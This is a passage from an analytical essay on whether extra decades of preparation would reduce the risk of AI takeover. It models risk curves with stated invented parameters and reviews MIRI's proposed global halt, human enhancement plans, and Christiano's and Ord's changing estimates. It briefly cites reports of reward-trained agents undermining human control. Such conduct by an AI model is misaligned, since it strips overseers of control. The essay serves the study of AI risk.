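Most of this needs legislation. Bloomberg reported in November that President Donald Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Soares had put less hope in governments than in companies, and so far events in the United States fit his view. A few months is a short test if laws take six to ten years, but in a fast takeoff, a law that takes six years would arrive too late.

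None of these responses shows that the extra time would be enough. A wait of 60 to 90 days might be long enough for much of the rapid early progress that Bostrom expects once researchers have a finished AGI to study. But it would help little if alignment needs even one of Soares's 25-year chunks of sequential work. Outside evaluators could stop a model that fails their tests, but they would have no grounds for stopping a misaligned model that passes.

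## How much extra decades would lower the risk on the pessimists' premises

Suppose governments went much further than Amodei proposes and kept everyone from building dangerous AI for another thirty years. The benefit would depend on how quickly the risk falls during that time. Let *R*(*t*) be the probability of catastrophe if people prepare for *t* more years before anyone runs a system able to cause one. The early pessimists never drew this curve, but their premises affect its shape.

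### A steady decline

In the simplest case, the risk falls by the same fraction each year:

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × e^(−*kt*).

Here *R*₀ is the risk with no further preparation, and *k* is the yearly rate at which preparation reduces it. This illustration uses an *R*₀ of 90%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The values of *k* are invented. After 30 years, the risk is about 20% if *k* is 5% a year and about 77% if *k* is 0.5% a year. Reducing the risk to 10% takes 44 years at the higher rate and 439 at the lower one.

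Two people can agree that dangerous AI will arrive in 2056 and still disagree about whether it will probably kill everyone. To settle that, they would need to know how much a year of preparation achieves, which depends on how many researchers do the work, whether those researchers choose the right problems, and whether their results hold for more capable systems.

Extra time can help even when alignment research is on course to finish after unfriendly AI. Wei Dai gave an example in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and people do 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on Friendly AI. If the economy never grows, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35.

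Friendly AI has only 100 of its 2,000 units by then in either case, so waiting longer doesn't help if the research ratio stays the same. Dai valued the extra years because something might change the ratio during that time. If such a change had a 2% chance of happening each year, it would have an 87% chance of happening within 100 years but only a 51% chance within 35. Yudkowsky added that the most likely sources of change were the movements around rational thinking and effective altruism, which were growing faster than the economy.

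### Waiting for a chain of steps

If alignment needs a chain of dependent steps and nothing works until the last one is done, the risk stays flat and then drops suddenly. If the chain takes 40 years, the first 30 years of delay don't lower the risk, and nearly all of the reduction comes in the next ten. Soares's thousand person-years example has this shape, which is why he thought losing two years could be fatal. But nobody knows how long the chain is, so a sensible estimate has to average over many possible lengths, and on that average each extra year lowers the risk a little.

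Ideas also arrive irregularly. One critic of Yudkowsky's sigmoid example argued that a simple, powerful idea has a small chance of turning up at any time, so someone might find it on the first day. That is a good reply if only one idea is missing. An idea that takes 25 years to find on average has a 70% chance of being found within 30 years. But if alignment needs four such ideas, and researchers must find each one before they can look for the next, the chance of finding all four is about 3% within 30 years and 40% within 80.

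### Waiting for the real system

The risk might also fall very little until researchers have the finished system to study, as in Bostrom's "safety windfall". Suppose early preparation cuts the remaining risk by only 0.5% a year, but one year of work on the finished system halves it. That single year reduces the risk as much as about 139 years of earlier preparation. In that case, whether developers pause to study the system matters much more than whether it arrives in 2035 or 2055.

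The table below starts every case at 90%, and assumes that finding all the missing ideas removes the risk completely.

| Invented assumption | Risk after 10 years | After 30 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline of 5% a year | 55% | 20% | 2% |
| Steady decline of 0.5% a year | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| One missing idea, 25 years on average | 60% | 27% | 4% |
| Four such ideas in sequence | 90% | 87% | 54% |
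| Decline of 0.5% a year, then a year of study that halves the risk | 43% | 39% | 30% |

In the case with four ideas, researchers would probably have found one after 30 years, but the risk would hardly have changed. A long period without visible success can therefore mean either that time does not help or that the work is partly done.

### Why even a century might not be enough

Yudkowsky now seems to expect extra time to lower the risk very little. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that "non-upgraded" alignment researchers with a hundred years to work would choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end. If he means this is more likely than not, a risk that starts at 90% and falls by the same proportion each year would have to fall by less than 0.6% a year.

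He also thought a hundred years would be long enough if people could try again after each catastrophe. The two guesses are consistent if researchers mainly lack a way to tell when they are wrong. Suppose their work produces nine convincing but wrong proposals for every right one. If researchers cannot tell which proposals are right, the one they choose has a 90% chance of failing, and another century of work would not change that if the ratio stayed the same. If they could reject 99% of the wrong proposals and keep all the right ones, the chance of failure would be about 8%.

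On this view, extra decades help only if people's judgement improves during them. That might happen without anyone becoming more intelligent. Doctors got much better at rejecting useless treatments after they adopted randomised trials in the 1940s. But doctors could learn from trials of bad drugs because most of the world survived them, which would not be true of a failed first critical try at alignment.

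### MIRI's call for a halt

MIRI changed its plans as its expected lead time shrank. By its own account, it began its newer research directions in 2017 after the funding and progress of AI projects made its leaders worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. MIRI now writes that its "efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", and it wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

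Yudkowsky and Soares made the public case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would cause human extinction. They propose a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms.

In a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team propose that a coalition led by the United States and China postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than many near-leading models used by late 2025. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in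 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after ten years a training run just under the limit could do what takes about a thousand times as much computing power today.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries agreed to stop but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. So only a global halt could provide decades. Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study by the same team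 compares four government responses. The team judged the risk unacceptable in all but one, in which governments build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long time.

If preparation cuts the risk by only 0.5% a year (*k* = 0.5%), a thirty-year halt would still leave it at 77%. The halt could be worthwhile anyway, because people would have thirty more years before facing that risk. Bostrom's formula counts ordinary deaths among people now alive as a harm of waiting. Under this formula, the wait would end after about 20 years whether *k* is 5% or 0.5%, leaving a risk of 32% or 81% respectively. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep waiting, and they want people to use the time to make *k* larger.

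### Enhancing the researchers

Their favoured method is to make human researchers more intelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, describes hypothetical people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. In the example with nine wrong proposals, they would be the people who could reject those nine.

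Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives, so they would not pose an alignment problem like AI's. They accept that such a group could try to seize power, and recommend starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution. They are very unsure whether the plan would work, and want research on other routes that do not depend on AI. Even many enhanced researchers might need "years or decades" to solve alignment. The plan could not work during an AI race, so the AI companies would have to shut down first.

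A commenter on *New cause area*, an online proposal to fund human intelligence amplification, objected that an enhanced person born today could not do research for at least 20 to 25 years. If the research then took another 20 years, the halt would have to last 40 to 45 years. Enhancing adults might be quicker. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's site, lists an analysis of whether genes in adults' brain cells could be edited, and speculation about connecting brains to computers.

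Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks would have made the theory necessary, so a person can sometimes find the right answer without failing repeatedly first. But Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that did not work. Even with his great ability, he could not reliably tell when he was wrong, and nobody has yet been able to observe the people who are supposed to do better.

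Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner, an objection Byrnes raised to Dai's similar plan. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, by the blogger tsvibt (2025), answers with a "reversal test", a kind of argument Bostrom had used. It argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. The first step is less obvious than it sounds. When someone asked Yudkowsky in 2013 whether dumber politicians would improve the chances of Friendly AI, he said yes, provided that they slowed growth or cut science funding and made no other relevant mistakes, though he worried that they would make some. A ban deals with Byrnes's objection better than the reversal test does, because it would stop enhanced people from joining the race to build AI.

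The enhancement plan partly fits the older view. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that slower growth "gives us more time to get the job done", and he had considered working on human enhancement long before then. But in 2013 he wanted existing researchers to have until 2055 rather than 2035. He now wants a delay of uncertain length, and expects it to succeed only if much more capable people do the work.

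MIRI's failure to solve alignment is only weak evidence that extra decades would lower the risk so little. Researchers have done a few thousand researcher-years of technical alignment work in total, while a field of today's size would do about 60,000 in a century. If alignment needs several ideas that each build on the last, we would expect little success in the first few decades even if a century might be enough.

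### Christiano's change of mind

Christiano, who gave the 2013 argument about growth less than a 1% chance of being right, has become much more alarmed. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of very powerful AI at a fairly modest 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would total only 11.5% over three years, so he expected the danger to grow.

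Two months later he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk" of AI taking over within three years. In the published lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he compares the risk to a coin flip if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He expects them to go more slowly, so he hopes the risk is much lower, but he thinks it is still exceptionally high under realistic policies. He warns that any such number is a subjective opinion.

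Faster progress explains much of the change. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that the OpenAI board member raised his estimate of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds within two months. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed about 40% of them acceptably by November, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he calls October's advances in mathematics an "extremely alarming warning shot" for many people and asks what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way.

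In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. Christiano now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz thinks that, except for the timing, Christiano is describing much the same world he might have described in 2016.

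An estimate of the danger over a fixed period rises automatically when arrival dates move closer, because

chance of takeover within a year = chance that superintelligence arrives within the year × chance that it takes over if it does.

Suppose the last term stays at 30%. If the chance of arrival rises from 13% to 33%, the chance of takeover rises from 4% to 10%, even though nobody has changed their mind about alignment. In the November interview, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Estimates of this kind depend on arrival dates, but we can't infer from that whether more years of preparation would make superintelligence safer when it came.

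Christiano may also think alignment is harder than he used to. In his September statement, he gives the "continued difficulty of alignment" as a reason for concern and cites recent incidents as evidence that agents trained to get high scores may undermine human control. He also expects that fully automated AI research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than people have made in the nearly ten years since the transformer. Progress that fast would make the technical problem harder and leave less time to solve it. His estimates combine all of these effects, so they don't isolate the effect of the dates.

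None of this requires Christiano to accept Yudkowsky's argument about sequential work. His main reasons are that companies train AI to seek reward, that automation could make progress very fast, and that the leading laboratories have poor security. A company that paused might have its model stolen and end up in a closer race with a less careful rival. Christiano wants developers to slow down while they improve their security and methods. But he also runs the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case present methods fail completely.

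### Ord's broad timelines

In 2014 Ord used survey medians of 2040 and 2050. His *Broad Timelines* now gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Although the definitions differ, the time remaining until the median date has fallen from at least 26 years to 12, mostly because 12 years have passed. Ord gives an 80% chance that such AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from March 2026.

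The importance of his wide range depends on *k*. If the risk starts at 90% and falls by 5% a year, it is 77% for an arrival in three years and under 1% for an arrival in a hundred. If it falls by 0.5% a year, the risks are 89% and 55%. Someone who expects preparation to work quickly should therefore become much more pessimistic when dates move closer, but anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that unenhanced researchers would fail even with a century has less reason to.

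Ord mainly draws conclusions about planning. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

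He does not assume that later is always safer. By 2035, China may have a stronger chip industry, or may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. The public may have stopped listening to people who warned of an AI catastrophe that has not come. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord favoured a moratorium on superintelligence but accepted that it could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. In these cases the curve would rise for a while.

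He still expects time to help on balance, largely through politics. If progress is gradual, he thinks increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible and an agreement between the United States and China more plausible. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will restart automatically, while a moratorium would require a convincing case for going ahead first.

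Ord, Christiano and Yudkowsky have all said a good deal about when superintelligence might arrive, but one cannot work out from an arrival date and a total risk how the risk varies with the date. One could learn more by asking each of them for the risk if superintelligence arrives in 2028, 2038 or 2068, and repeating the question every few years. If they had changed their minds only about when it will arrive, their answers for each year would stay the same.
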